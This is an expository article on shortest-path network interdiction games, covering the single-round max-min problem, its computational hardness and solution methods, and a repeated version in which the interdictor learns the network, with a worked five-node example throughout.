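# Repeated shortest-path interdiction games with a limited blocking budget

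## The single-round game

In a shortest-path interdiction game, one player, the interdictor, blocks a limited number of links in a network. The other player, the evader, then takes the shortest remaining route from a fixed start to a fixed destination. The repeated game is played over many rounds on the same network. The interdictor can move the blocks between rounds and may know only part of the network at first. Borrero, Prokopyev and Sauré (2016), in *Sequential Shortest Path Interdiction with Incomplete Information*, studied an interdictor who has to learn the network by watching where the evader goes. Ketkov and Prokopyev (2018), in *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information*, studied how an evader who plans ahead can exploit such an interdictor. Both papers build on an older problem with a single round and a fully known network.

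### The network and the max-min problem

Ketkov and Prokopyev write the network as G = (N, A), where N is a set of nodes (places) and A is a set of arcs. An arc is a one-way link between two nodes, so a road open in both directions counts as two arcs. The evader incurs a cost c_a ≥ 0 for using arc a. The evader starts at the source, s, and wants to reach the sink, f. A path P is a chain of arcs from s to f that visits no node twice, and its cost ℓ(P) is the sum of its arcs' costs. The lowest cost of any path in the network is z(G). In this literature, "shortest" means lowest-cost, whatever the costs measure.

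The interdictor has a budget k and chooses a set I of at most k arcs, which the evader then cannot use. The network that remains is G[A \ I], and the evader takes its shortest path. The interdictor wants that path to be as expensive as possible, which gives a maximum wrapped around a minimum:

z* = max { z(G[A \ I]) : I ⊆ A, |I| ≤ k }, where z(G[A \ I]) = min { ℓ(P) : P is a path from s to f that avoids I }

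The evader solves the inner minimum and the interdictor solves the outer maximum. Any set I that achieves the maximum is a set of k most vital arcs, which Malik, Mittal and Gupta (1989) define in *The k most vital arcs in the shortest path problem* as the arcs whose removal most increases the shortest distance between the two chosen nodes. The full-information value z* is the length of the evader's path when the interdictor knows the whole network and blocks optimally. Removing an arc never gives the evader a new path, so an extra block cannot shorten the evader's best path, though it may not lengthen it either.

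### A five-node example

A small network, adapted from one that Ketkov and Prokopyev use, is enough to show most of what can happen. It has nodes 1 to 5, with source 1 and sink 4, and seven arcs:

- 1→2, 2→3 and 3→4, each at cost 1
- 1→3 and 2→4, each at cost 3
- 1→5 at cost 10, and 5→4 at cost 0

Four paths lead from 1 to 4. The shortest is 1→2→3→4, with a total length of 3. The paths 1→2→4 and 1→3→4 each skip one of its middle nodes and have a total length of 4. The path 1→5→4 has a total length of 10. With these four totals, it is easy to find the best blocks for each budget by hand.

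| Budget k | Best blocks | Shortest path left | Evader pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1→2→3→4 | 3 |
| 1 | 1→2, or 2→3, or 3→4 | 1→2→4 or 1→3→4, depending on the block | 4 |
| 2 | 1→2 and 3→4, or 1→2 and 1→3, or 2→4 and 3→4 | 1→5→4 | 10 |
| 3 | any of those pairs, plus 1→5 or 5→4 | none | no path exists |

The first block lengthens the evader's shortest path by 1, and the second lengthens it by a further 6. Returns increase, contrary to what one might expect, because a single block only pushes the evader onto a path that is nearly as short. The interdictor gets a large gain only after closing all three short paths, and no single arc lies on all of them.

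This is also why choosing arcs one at a time can fail. Suppose the interdictor has a budget of 2 and first blocks 2→3, which is one of the best single blocks. The evader's cost rises from 3 to 4. Two paths of cost 4 remain, 1→2→4 and 1→3→4, and they share no arc, so a second block cannot stop both and the cost stays at 4. Starting with 1→2 and then blocking 3→4 would have raised the cost to 10.

This failure can occur even when there is no tie for the best first block. In the example above, 1→2 was an equally good first choice, and a better tie-breaking rule would have picked it. But suppose a network has arcs s→u, s→v, u→w, v→w and w→f of length 1, arcs u→f and v→f of length 3, and a direct arc s→f of length 10. The best single block is w→f, which raises the shortest-path length from 3 to 4, while every other single block leaves it at 3. The best pair is s→u and s→v, which raises the length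 to 10, while any pair that includes w→f raises it only to 4. The best pair therefore need not contain the best single arc, so the interdictor cannot rely on a ranking of individual arcs to choose which ones to block together.

Checking every combination of arcs always finds the best blocks, but it becomes slow as the network and budget grow. The five-node network has only 21 pairs of arcs, while a network of 100 arcs has more than 75 million ways to place five blocks. Bar-Noy, Khuller and Schieber (1995) proved the general problem NP-hard in *The Complexity of Finding Most Vital Arcs and Nodes*.

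### Who moves first

The interdictor commits to a set of blocks, and the evader sees them before choosing a path. Economists call a game with this order of play a Stackelberg game. The interdictor is the leader and the evader is the follower. In the single-round version, both players also know the network and its edge lengths, so the interdictor can work out the evader's reply to each possible set of blocks before committing to one.

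The interdictor moves first, so the evader sees the blocks before choosing a path, and the blocks can only worsen the evader's best remaining option. If the evader had to announce a path first, one block anywhere along it would end the journey, and the comparison of budgets above would be pointless.

Some blocks are easier for real evaders to see than others. Radiation monitors at a border crossing are large and hard to hide, while a buried sensor or an unmarked car is easier to conceal. There is still a good reason to start with an evader who sees every block. Once the interdictor has removed the set I, any journey that reaches the sink has length at least z(G[A \ I]), because it has to use arcs outside I. This holds even if the evader runs into a block and has to turn back. The interdictor can therefore treat z* as a guaranteed minimum, though an evader who doesn't know where the blocks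 are may travel farther.

### Blocks that cut the network

In the last row of the table, where k = 3, the interdictor can leave the evader with no path at all. A set of arcs is a cut if every path from source to sink uses at least one of them. The smallest cuts in the five-node network have three arcs, since the paths 1→2→4, 1→3→4 and 1→5→4 share no arc and each needs a separate block. When a cut is blocked, the inner minimum is over an empty set. One can define the evader's cost as infinite, but that value would be the same for every cut and would make any total over several rounds that includes it infinite.

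Most models therefore rule the case out. Ketkov and Prokopyev assume that no set of k arcs forms a cut between s and f, which they describe as a technical condition to ensure that the evader always has a path. Their version of the five-node network adds an arc, 1→4, with the same cost as the detour through node 5. If this arc also has cost 10, a budget of 3 leaves the evader with a path of cost 10.

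The assumption is more than technical when the model is read as a description of something real, because it limits the theory to interdictors who lack the resources to block every route, such as those who cannot seal a border completely. If a cut is possible but a modeller still wants a finite answer, one simple repair is to add a direct arc from source to sink that the interdictor cannot block. The cost of this arc represents the cost of giving up the trip or making it by some other means.

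### Removing an arc or delaying it

So far, blocking an arc has meant removing it. *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction* (Israeli and Wood, 2002) defines interdiction more broadly, as an attack that either destroys an arc or increases its effective length. In the second case, the evader can still use the arc, but its length rises from c_a to c_a + d_a, where d_a is a delay known in advance. *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, 2026) uses the delay form, with a budget that limits how many arcs the interdictor may slow down.

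Removal and delay can give different answers on the same network. Suppose that blocking any arc of the five-node network adds 2 to its cost instead of closing it. A budget of 1 still raises the evader's cost from 3 to 4. With a budget of 2, the interdictor does best by delaying 1→2 and 3→4. The three originally lowest-cost paths then cost 7, 6 and 6, so the evader's cost is 6, compared with 10 under removal. Two other pairs did equally well under removal, 1→2 with 1→3 and 2→4 with 3→4. Under delay, each of these pairs leaves 1→2→3→4 at cost 5, because only one of the two delayed arcs is on that path. A third delay does not raise the evader's cost above 6.

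Large delays behave much like removal. If each delay is at least 6, two delays can raise the evader's cost to 10, as two removals do. However, delays never leave the evader without a path, so a model that uses them needs no assumption about cuts. Removal is simpler to state and needs no data on how much each block slows the evader. Ketkov and Prokopyev use removal in the repeated game.

*Maximizing the minimum source-sink path subject to a budget constraint* (Fulkerson and Harding, 1977) studies a version in which the interdictor can lengthen arcs by any amount, using budget in proportion to the added length. If each unit of length uses one unit of budget, 2 units are enough to raise the shortest path in the five-node network from 3 to 5, with one unit each on 1→2 and 3→4. Each further unit of path length takes 2 units of budget, because the interdictor has to lengthen two separate paths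 at the same pace, so reaching 10 takes 12 units in all. This version is much easier to solve than the all-or-nothing one because it reduces to a minimum-cost flow problem.

### Where the problem came from

Military research on interdiction began with railways, and the first problem was how to cut a network, not how to lengthen the routes through it. *Fundamentals of a Method for Evaluating Rail Net Capacities* (Harris and Ross, 1955), a secret RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force dated October 1955, offered a quick way to estimate how much traffic the rail system of western Russia and its satellite states could carry, and how different plans of air attack would affect it. Harris and Ross used "interdiction" to mean the interruption of rail movement by air power. According to *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* (Schrijver, 2012), their model had 44 vertices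 and 105 edges. It gave a maximum flow of 163,000 tons from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe, and a set of links with exactly that total capacity, which they labelled the bottleneck. The Pentagon declassified the study in 1999 at Schrijver's request.

Harris and Ross also criticised the specialists of their day for treating a rail network as a set of separate through lines. They pointed out that even if every one of a set of independent lines is out of action, the surviving pieces may join into other routes that still carry the traffic. This happens in the five-node network. Its two through lines, 1→2→3→4 and 1→5→4, share no arc. An interdictor who blocks 2→3 and 5→4 puts both lines out of action, but the evader still gets through at cost 4.

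Research moved from capacity to distance in stages. *Some Methods for Determining the Most Vital Link in a Railway Network* (Wollmer, 1963), also written at RAND, looks for the single link most worth attacking. This is the link whose loss most reduces the number of trains that can get through if the enemy has trains to spare, or the link whose loss forces trains onto the longest routes if the enemy is short of them. The second case is close to shortest-path interdiction. Fulkerson and Harding's divisible budget followed in 1977, and *Most vital links and nodes in weighted networks* (Corley and Sha, 1982) covers the loss of whole links and nodes. Israeli and Wood then formulated the problem as a max-min program with a limited interdiction budget, which is where most later authors start, and gave faster ways to solve it.

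### What the costs and blocks stand for

In the usual smuggling application, as Ketkov and Prokopyev describe it, nodes are geographical locations and paths are possible routes. The cost of an arc may be the effort of moving a unit of illegal material along it, or it may be based on the chance of detection. Blocks are sensors, road or helicopter patrols or, in military settings, attacks.

Path costs add along a route, so the probabilities of escaping detection, which multiply, have to be converted. If the evader gets through arc a unnoticed with probability p_a, independently of the other arcs, then setting c_a = −ln p_a turns the product into a sum. For example, two arcs with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 have costs of about 0.105 and 0.223, and the total of 0.328 corresponds to a 72 per cent chance of getting through both. The shortest path is then the one on which the evader is most likely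 to escape notice. Hartmann and Naghizadeh similarly interpret their arc costs as logarithms of the probability of exposure, with checkpoints and border patrols as the interdictions that add to them.

On this reading, a detector is a delay rather than a removal, unless it never misses. A detector that catches half of those who would otherwise have slipped past adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the length of its arc, and the smuggler may still use that arc. The thesis *Stochastic network interdiction* uses a model of this kind, in which the authorities install a limited number of detectors and the smuggler, knowing where they are and how well they work, takes the most reliable path. Unlike in the basic game, the authorities know only a probability distribution over the smuggler's origin and destination when they choose the sites.

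Unlike a fixed detector, a patrol helicopter can cover a different valley tomorrow, so the people who assign it have to decide again every day. Ketkov and Prokopyev cite monitoring and patrolling, where the interdictor must periodically reallocate resources among locations, as a reason to study the game over many rounds, with each block lasting one round.

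## How hard it is to choose the best arcs, and how it is done

An interdictor who moves the blocks every round has to solve the single-round problem each time, on the part of the network known at that point. This is quick with one block, but when the budget grows with the network, probably no fast method can find the best answer on every network, or even always come close. In practice, integer programming can still solve grids of about 150 nodes in seconds.

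### One block, or a few

With a budget of 1, the interdictor needs to consider only the arcs on the current shortest path, because blocking any other arc leaves that path open. If the path visits no node twice, it has at most |N| − 1 arcs. The interdictor can block each arc on the path in turn and recompute the shortest path with Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for nonnegative costs. In the five-node network, this takes three trials instead of seven.

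In *The k most vital arcs in the shortest path problem*, Malik, Mittal and Gupta reduced the time for all these trials to about that of a single run of Dijkstra's algorithm. The method suits networks whose links run both ways. It computes the distance from the source to every node, and from every node to the sink, only once. When a link on the shortest path is blocked, some nodes lose their usual route from the source. The best detour crosses into that part of the network over one other link, so its length is the distance from the source to that link, plus the link's length, plus the distance from its far end to the sink. With one-way arcs this sum can be wrong, because the usual route from the far end to the sink may use the blocked arc.

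The same observation narrows the search for larger budgets. Any set of blocks that raises the evader's cost must include an arc of the current shortest path. Once that arc is blocked, raising the cost further requires blocking an arc of the new shortest path, and so on. In the five-node network with k = 2, the interdictor has three choices for the first block and two for the second, so it examines six branches instead of all 21 pairs.

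For any fixed k, even checking every possible set of k arcs takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Croella, Furini and colleagues (2026), in *An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem*, count on the order of m^k sets in a network with m arcs, each requiring a shortest-path calculation. But the exponent is k, so with ten blocks, doubling the number of arcs multiplies the number of sets by about a thousand.

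### Why larger budgets are hard

When k can be any number, the problem is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem whose answers a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists assume that no such method exists (P ≠ NP).

Ball, Golden and Vohra (1989), in *Finding the most vital arcs in a network*, proved that the problem is NP-hard when each arc has its own removal cost and the interdictor has a fixed total budget. To see why unequal costs make it hard, suppose the evader has to pass through a series of stages, each with a zero-length arc and a detour. Blocking the zero-length arc of stage i uses w_i of the budget and forces the evader onto a detour of length v_i, which is too expensive to block. Choosing which arcs to block is then the knapsack problem, an NP-hard problem in which one packs the most valuable items into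 a bag with a weight limit.

This example would be trivial if every block used one unit of budget, because the interdictor would force the k longest detours. The hardness of the k most vital arcs problem therefore needed a separate proof, which Bar-Noy, Khuller and Schieber gave in *The Complexity of Finding Most Vital Arcs and Nodes*. Their proof holds even when every arc has length 1. They also found a counterexample to the exact algorithm that Malik, Mittal and Gupta had proposed for k arcs.

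In *On Short Paths Interdiction Problems*, Khachiyan, Boros and colleagues (2007) show where the difficulty comes from with a reduction from the vertex cover problem. That problem, which is NP-hard, is to choose k of a graph's n vertices so that every edge has at least one chosen end. They build a network from the graph as follows.

- A main road runs s→u₁→u₂→…→uₙ→t, with one node for each vertex and t as the sink. Each arc from one u node to the next has length 1, and every other arc in the network has length 0, so the road has length n − 1.
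- Each vertex i has a gate, an arc from i′ to i″. The evader can leave the road at uᵢ to enter the gate, and can return to the road at uᵢ after passing through it.
- Each edge between vertices i and j, with i < j, becomes an arc from i″ to j′.

The interdictor can block only the gates. If gates i and j are both open and an edge joins them, the evader can leave the road at uᵢ, go through both gates and rejoin the road at uⱼ, which shortens the trip by j − i. The evader therefore must travel the full n − 1 only if the interdictor has blocked a gate at at least one end of every edge, so that the blocked gates form a vertex cover. For a triangle, where the road has length 2, blocking one gate leaves an edge with both gates open, and the evader travels at most 1. Blocking two gates covers all three edges and forces the evader to travel 2. A fast algorithm for the interdiction problem would therefore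 also solve vertex cover quickly.

Khachiyan and colleagues protect the other arcs without a special rule by replacing each one with too many parallel copies to close within the budget. Croella and colleagues adapt the reduction to show that the problem stays hard when every set of blocks within the budget leaves the evader a path. Ketkov and Prokopyev's assumption that no k arcs form a cut therefore does not make the problem easier. The numbers in this version also stay small, so the hardness does not depend on enormous lengths or costs. In contrast, dynamic programming solves the knapsack example quickly when its numbers are small.

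How the budget is divided matters more. Suppose each node v has its own allowance k(v) for blocking the arcs that leave it, and the interdictor cannot move blocks between nodes. Khachiyan and colleagues solve this case with an extension of Dijkstra's algorithm that works backwards from the sink. At each node, the interdictor blocks the evader's k(v) best onward options, leaving the next best. If the interdictor may block two arcs out of node 1 of the five-node network and none elsewhere, the onward options from node 1 have lengths 3, 4 and 10, so the evader must take the one of length 10. This method does not work with a shared budget, because a block used at one node is no longer available at another.

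### Limits on approximation

An interdictor might settle for blocks that are nearly the best. An algorithm approximates z* within a factor c if it always finds blocks that make the evader's shortest path at least z*/c long. Khachiyan and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor below 2.

The proof starts from a graph whose vertices fall into three groups, with edges only between different groups. Vertex cover is still NP-hard on such graphs. The proof shortens the main road to a length of 2, with three u nodes, one per group. If k gates cover every edge, the interdictor can force the evader to travel a distance of 2. If no k gates do, some edge always stays usable and lets the evader skip at least one unit, so the evader travels at most 1. An algorithm that always got more than half of the best value would tell these two cases apart and so decide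 an NP-hard question.

One can also fix a target distance d and ask for the fewest arcs that must be blocked to achieve it. Under the same assumption, Khachiyan and colleagues showed that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates this number within a factor below about 1.36. The assumption also rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the best distance within a factor below 2, even if the algorithm may exceed the budget by up to about 3 per cent.

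The target-distance problem is hard even for very short paths. *Extending Courcelle's Theorem with Optimality Predicates* (2026) reports that, when every edge has length 1, it is NP-complete to decide whether removing a given number of edges is enough to destroy all paths of length at most 4. A fast algorithm exists when both the length limit and the treewidth are small. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree, so the algorithm helps with sparse, branching networks and much less with city grids.

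Lee (2017), in *Improved Hardness for Cut, Interdiction, and Firefighter Problems*, went further and showed that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate shortest-path interdiction within any constant factor, even if it may exceed the budget by a constant factor. The conjecture, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, holds that a certain family of constraint puzzles is hard to solve even approximately.

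Connectivity interdiction is different. In this problem, the attacker removes edges to make the remaining network as easy as possible to split in two. *A Lagrangian Approach to Interdiction of Linear Minimization Problems* (2026) gives an algorithm that gets within any chosen error ε of the best answer, with a running time that grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

All these limits concern the worst case. They leave open whether a particular road network is hard, and exact methods often do well.

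### Turning two players into one program

The usual exact method rewrites the max-min problem as a single maximization. It begins with the evader's shortest path as a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Let y_a be 1 if the evader uses arc a and 0 otherwise:

minimize Σ c_a y_a, subject to: flow out minus flow in equals 1 at s, −1 at f and 0 at every other node; y_a ≥ 0

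The constraints require one unit of flow to go from source to sink. The flow can split across paths, but splitting never gives a lower cost than the best single path, so the minimum is the shortest-path cost.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives each node v a label π_v:

maximize π_f, subject to: π_s = 0; π_v − π_u ≤ c_a for every arc a from u to v

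Adding up the constraints along any path from s to f shows that π_f cannot exceed that path's cost. Setting each label to the node's shortest distance from s satisfies every constraint and makes π_f equal the cost of the shortest path. The shortest-path cost is therefore the maximum value of π_f.

Blocks enter as added length. Let x_a be 1 if the interdictor blocks arc a, and let M_a be a delay long enough to make the blocked arc useless. The evader can still choose any path in the original network, so the constraints on the flow stay the same and only the lengths change. Both players' problems are now maximizations, and they merge into one:

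maximize π_f, subject to: π_s = 0; π_v − π_u ≤ c_a + M_a x_a for every arc a from u to v; Σ x_a ≤ k; each x_a is 0 or 1

This is Israeli and Wood's mixed-integer program. In the five-node network with k = 2 and every delay set to 6, blocking 1→2 and 3→4 permits the labels 0, 7, 3, 10 and 10 for nodes 1 to 5. The sink is node 4, so the value is 10, which is correct.

### Why very large delays weaken the bounds

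To make a delay long enough, Israeli and Wood suggest setting it to the number of nodes times the largest arc cost, which is more than any path can cost. In the five-node network, that is 50. The answer is then correct, but with such a large delay the solver may take much longer to prove that the answer is correct.

Solvers for integer programs use branch and bound. They first let each x_a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easy linear program whose value is an upper bound on the true answer. Then they split the problem into cases, such as x_a = 0 and x_a = 1, and drop any case whose bound is no better than the best solution found so far. If the bounds are far above the true values, the solver can drop few cases.

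Fractional blocks make the bounds too high. With a delay of 50, a tenth of a block adds 5 to an arc's length, so the relaxed interdictor can spread two blocks over many arcs and lengthen all of them. In the five-node network, the best fractional plan puts about 0.71 of a block on each of 1→2 and 3→4 and 0.59 on 1→5. Every path is then at least 39.3 long, though no plan that uses whole blocks can make the shortest path longer than 10.

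| Delay on every blocked arc | Answer of the integer program | Bound with fractional blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 (wrong) | 9 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 39.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 672.7 |

A delay that is too short is worse, because the evader then benefits from using a blocked arc and the program understates the interdictor's best result.

Croella and colleagues found the smallest delays that let the program give the right evader cost for every affordable set of blocks. For each affordable set that includes the arc from u to v, they compare the evader's true cost with the length of the trip that goes from the source to u, over the blocked arc, and from v to the sink, while avoiding the other blocks. If that trip is shorter than the true cost, the delay has to make up the difference. The smallest valid delay for the arc is therefore the largest such difference over all the sets.

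For the five-node network with k = 2, this rule gives a delay of 7 for 1→2 and 3→4, 6 for 1→3 and 2→4, 1 for 2→3, and 0 for 1→5 and 5→4. The last two arcs need no delay because the path 1→5→4 already costs 10, and no pair of blocks can raise the evader's cost above that. With these delays at zero, the path caps the fractional bound at 10, so the solver can prove optimality without branching.

Finding the smallest delays this way requires enumerating the sets of blocks, which the method is meant to avoid on a large network. Croella and colleagues therefore also compute somewhat larger delays in polynomial time. They find families of paths that the budget cannot block completely, so the surviving paths limit how far the evader can be forced to travel. They tested these delays on a harder problem, in which the interdictor maximizes the sum of shortest distances between all pairs of nodes. Within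 1,800 seconds per network, the program solved 190 of 229 instances with the best of the new delays and 52 with the uniform one. On the 196 instances where they could compare the fractional bounds, the average excess over the best known value fell from 102.5 to 4.6 per cent.

### Covering decomposition

Israeli and Wood's other approach to arc removal avoids delays altogether. It uses the fact that the evader pays at least z exactly when the interdictor has blocked at least one arc on every path that costs less than z. This makes interdiction a covering problem, but there can be far too many paths to list, so the algorithm adds them one at a time:

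1. Find any set of at most k arcs that hits every path on the list. The list is empty at first.
2. Remove those arcs and compute the evader's shortest path.
3. If its cost is higher than the best found so far, record the blocks and the cost.
4. Add that path to the list and go back to step 1. Stop when no set of k arcs hits every path on the list.

On the five-node network with k = 2, a run might go like this:

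| Pass | Blocks tried | Evader's path | Cost | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1→2→3→4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2→3 | 1→2→4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1→2 | 1→3→4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1→2 and 3→4 | 1→5→4 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | no pair hits all four paths | | | 10 |

In the fifth pass, no two arcs can hit all four paths, because the last three share no arc. The algorithm therefore stops, and 10 is optimal.

The stopping rule works because no path on the list is longer than the best value found so far. If a set of blocks leaves one of these paths open, the evader can take it, so the set cannot improve on that value. Israeli and Wood use the term "supervalid inequalities" for the constraints that require each listed path to be blocked. These constraints may exclude solutions as good as the current best, but never a better one.

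The list can still grow long. *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction* (2026) gives one reason. If two shortest paths meet at an intermediate node, the evader can switch from one to the other there, and the resulting path is also a shortest path. Blocking one path before the node and the other after it leaves one of these combined paths open, so the algorithm then has to find that path and list it separately.

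In the repeated game, the interdictor can reuse its list of paths from earlier rounds if the known network only grows, because those paths still exist. It can test the previous round's blocks on the enlarged network to get a starting value, and then require the new blocks to include an arc from every stored path whose length is at most that value.

### How well the methods perform

Israeli and Wood reported in 2002 that their decomposition algorithms were orders of magnitude faster than solving the mixed-integer program directly. Besides covering, they tried a version of Benders decomposition, which also collects the evader's paths one at a time but keeps the delays in its constraints. Large delays therefore cause the same problems for it as for the mixed-integer program, and Israeli and Wood recommended covering for arc removal.

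Their test networks included square grids, with the source joined to the first column and the sink to the last. The original grids are no longer available, so Croella and colleagues generated new ones the same way, five for each size and budget, with random arc lengths from 1 to 10. They used their tighter delays in the single program and ran everything on a 2025 version of the commercial solver Gurobi. Every method in the table solved every grid within 1,800 seconds. The times are geometric means in seconds.

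| Grid | Budget k | Covering decomposition | Single program | Single program with supervalid inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 7 × 7 | 10 | 0.3 | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| 9 × 9 | 5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 9 × 9 | 10 | 1.4 | 40.7 | 17.5 |
| 12 × 12 | 5 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| 12 × 12 | 10 | 6.8 | 373.1 | 62.2 |

Covering was fastest in every group, and its lead was much larger with ten blocks than with five. The ranking is the same as in 2002, despite better delays. Croella and colleagues attribute the difference to the fractional bounds. On the original form of the grids, the covering bound averaged at most 3.86 per cent above the true value for any size and budget. With ten blocks, the single program's bound was 22 to 33 per cent too high, even when they computed the delays from the optimal value. A uniform delay of 10, the largest arc length, led to the wrong blocks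 on one grid.

The ranking reverses when many travellers cross the network at once. On 124 of the all-pairs instances, the single program solved 116 and covering solved 13. With so many travellers, a covering constraint only requires the interdictor to block at least one arc on any of many paths, so it rules out very few sets of blocks. The repeated game in this literature has one source and one sink, so covering is the natural choice for it, though the evidence comes from random grids of at most 12 × 12 and budgets of at most ten.

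Other recent work addresses related problems. *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic* builds a heuristic around the dual program for a problem that includes defence as well as attack. Hartmann and Naghizadeh apply machine learning to the case where interdictors must predict the arc costs. They use decision-focused learning, which trains the predictor on how good the resulting blocks are, because a prediction can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the few arcs that determine where the blocks should go.

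## The rules of the repeated game and their assumptions

The interdictor can learn more of the network from each journey in the game's T rounds, so its blocks in one round affect what it can block in the next.

### One round, step by step

Let A_0 be the set of arcs that the interdictor knows before play starts, along with their costs. It may be empty. The interdictor does know all the nodes, so what is missing is which of them have a direct link and what that link costs. The evader knows the whole network. In round t, under the rules that Ketkov and Prokopyev use, play runs as follows:

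1. The interdictor chooses a set I_t of at most k arcs from A_(t−1), the arcs known so far.
2. The evader sees I_t and travels from s to f along a path P_t that avoids it, at a cost of ℓ(P_t).
3. The interdictor sees the path, and so learns that its arcs exist and what each of them costs.
4. The set of known arcs becomes A_t = A_(t−1) ∪ P_t. The blocks expire, and the interdictor has k new ones for round t + 1.

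The evader tries to minimize the cumulative loss, ℓ(P_1) + … + ℓ(P_T), and the interdictor tries to maximize it. A greedy interdictor solves the single-round problem in each round, using only the known arcs. It blocks a set I of at most k known arcs that maximizes z(G[A_(t−1) \ I]).

Under this rule, the interdictor optimises over the known network, but the evader travels in the whole network. The interdictor expects the evader's path to have length z(G[A_(t−1) \ I_t]), but a greedy evader, who takes the shortest open path, travels a length of z(G[A \ I_t]). The whole network contains every known path, so the greedy evader's path is never longer than the interdictor expects, and it is shorter whenever an unknown arc gives a shorter route.

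### Why repetition alone changes nothing

Suppose both players know the whole network. If the interdictor blocks the same k most vital arcs in every round, the evader must take a path of length at least z* each time. An evader who always takes the shortest open path travels at most z* per round, because no k blocks can push the shortest path above z*. Over T rounds, the interdictor can therefore guarantee a total of at least T·z*, and the evader can prevent a higher one. In the five-node network with k = 2, z* is 10, so the total over five rounds is 50.

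Threats and promises cannot improve on this for either player. In many repeated games, players can sustain a bargain that suits them both by threatening to punish whoever breaks it, but here one player's gain is always the other's loss, so no bargain can suit both. Nothing carries over between rounds either, since the interdictor gets all k blocks back and nobody learns anything. Borrero, Prokopyev and Sauré point out in *Sequential Interdiction with Incomplete Information and Learning* that the usual single-round models treat repeated encounters this way, with the interdictor carrying out the same full-information solution every time.

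The argument assumes that the budget renews every round, since an interdictor with one stock of blocks for the whole game would have to decide when to use them. It also assumes that the evader sees the blocks, because otherwise the interdictor might gain by moving them unpredictably. Most importantly, it assumes that the interdictor knows the network. Without that knowledge, the interdictor may not be able to find the best blocks, and the blocks it tries determine which arcs the evader reveals.

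### Five rounds on the five-node network

Suppose the interdictor of the five-node network has a budget of 2 and knows no arcs at first, and that both players are greedy. One possible course of play is:

| Round | Blocks | Evader's path | Loss | Arcs revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1→2→3→4 | 3 | 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 |
| 2 | 1→2 and 2→3 | 1→3→4 | 4 | 1→3 |
| 3 | 3→4 and 1→3 | 1→2→4 | 4 | 2→4 |
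| 4 | 1→2 and 3→4 | 1→5→4 | 10 | 1→5, 5→4 |
| 5 | 1→2 and 3→4 | 1→5→4 | 10 | none |

In round 1 the interdictor has nothing to block. In round 2 it knows a single path, and blocking any one or two of its arcs would leave no known path open. All six choices look equally good, but the one in the table leaves open 1→3, which the interdictor has never seen. In round 3 it knows two paths and closes both, but the evader uses another unseen arc, 2→4. By round 4 it knows all three short paths and closes them by blocking 1→2 and 3→4. The evader has to go through node 5, which reveals the last two arcs. In round 5 the interdictor knows the whole network, finds that no pair of blocks can force a cost above 10, and repeats the same blocks. The cumulative loss is 31, compared with 50 for a fully informed interdictor, so the interdictor's regret is 19.

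The interdictor could have broken the tie in round 2 differently, by blocking 1→2 and 3→4. The evader's loss in that round is then 10, the most that any two blocks can cause, but the interdictor does not know that this is the maximum. The evader's detour has revealed 1→5→4, so the known network now consists of two separate paths, and a greedy interdictor moves one block onto the new path to close them both. This reopens one of the unseen short routes, and the evader's loss drops to 4. The losses over the five rounds are 3, 10, 4, 4 and 10, which again add up to 31.

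The totals are equal because the way the interdictor breaks ties changes only the order in which the evader takes the paths. In each of the first four rounds, the interdictor can close every path it knows, so the evader has to take a new one. The network has four paths, with costs of 3, 4, 4 and 10, and the evader uses each of them once before the interdictor knows everything. If the interdictor had kept the blocks from round 2 in place, the total would have been 43, but given what it knew, moving one of them looked like an improvement.

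### Costs, aims and endpoints

The arc costs are the same for both players and in every round. Because they never change, what the interdictor learns stays true, and it only needs to remember the list of known arcs. If costs could change, the interdictor might not notice. Suppose that after round 5 of the example, the cost of 1→3 rises from 3 to 20. The interdictor could then force a loss of 21 by blocking 1→2 and 1→5. But as long as it blocks 1→2 and 3→4, the evader keeps travelling through node 5 and never uses 1→3, so the interdictor never learns of the increase. The assumption of fixed costs fits distances and terrain better than, say, the chance of meeting a guard on a given night.

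Because both players use the same costs, the interdictor can rank the routes it knows as the evader does. This assumption is easiest to defend when the costs are distances or travel times. It is harder to defend when they represent the risk of detection, since the authorities probably know more about their own sensors than a smuggler does, and the smuggler may know more about which guards take bribes. *Shortest path network interdiction with asymmetric information* (2008) extends the single-round problem to cases where the two sides have different information.

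This is an interdiction problem in the strict sense because the two sides have opposed objectives. Borrero and colleagues describe the interdictor's aim as degrading the other side's performance as much as possible. The guarantee of z* per round and the argument that repetition alone changes nothing both depend on this opposition. Real agencies often have other aims as well. Police who hope to seize a shipment may prefer the smuggler to take a short, watched road rather than a long, unwatched one. When the aims only partly conflict, there may be arrangements that both sides prefer, such as lighter patrols in return for smugglers staying away from a town, and repetition could help keep them in place.

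The source and the sink also stay the same throughout, so the game has a single value z* and the interdictor always knows which journey it is trying to lengthen. If the destination varied, blocks that are equally good against one traveller could differ greatly against another. In the five-node network, three pairs of blocks force a traveller bound for node 4 to pay 10. Against a traveller bound for node 3, they do very different things:

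- 1→2 and 1→3 leave no path at all.
- 1→2 and 3→4 leave a path of cost 3.
- 2→4 and 3→4 leave the original shortest path, of cost 2.

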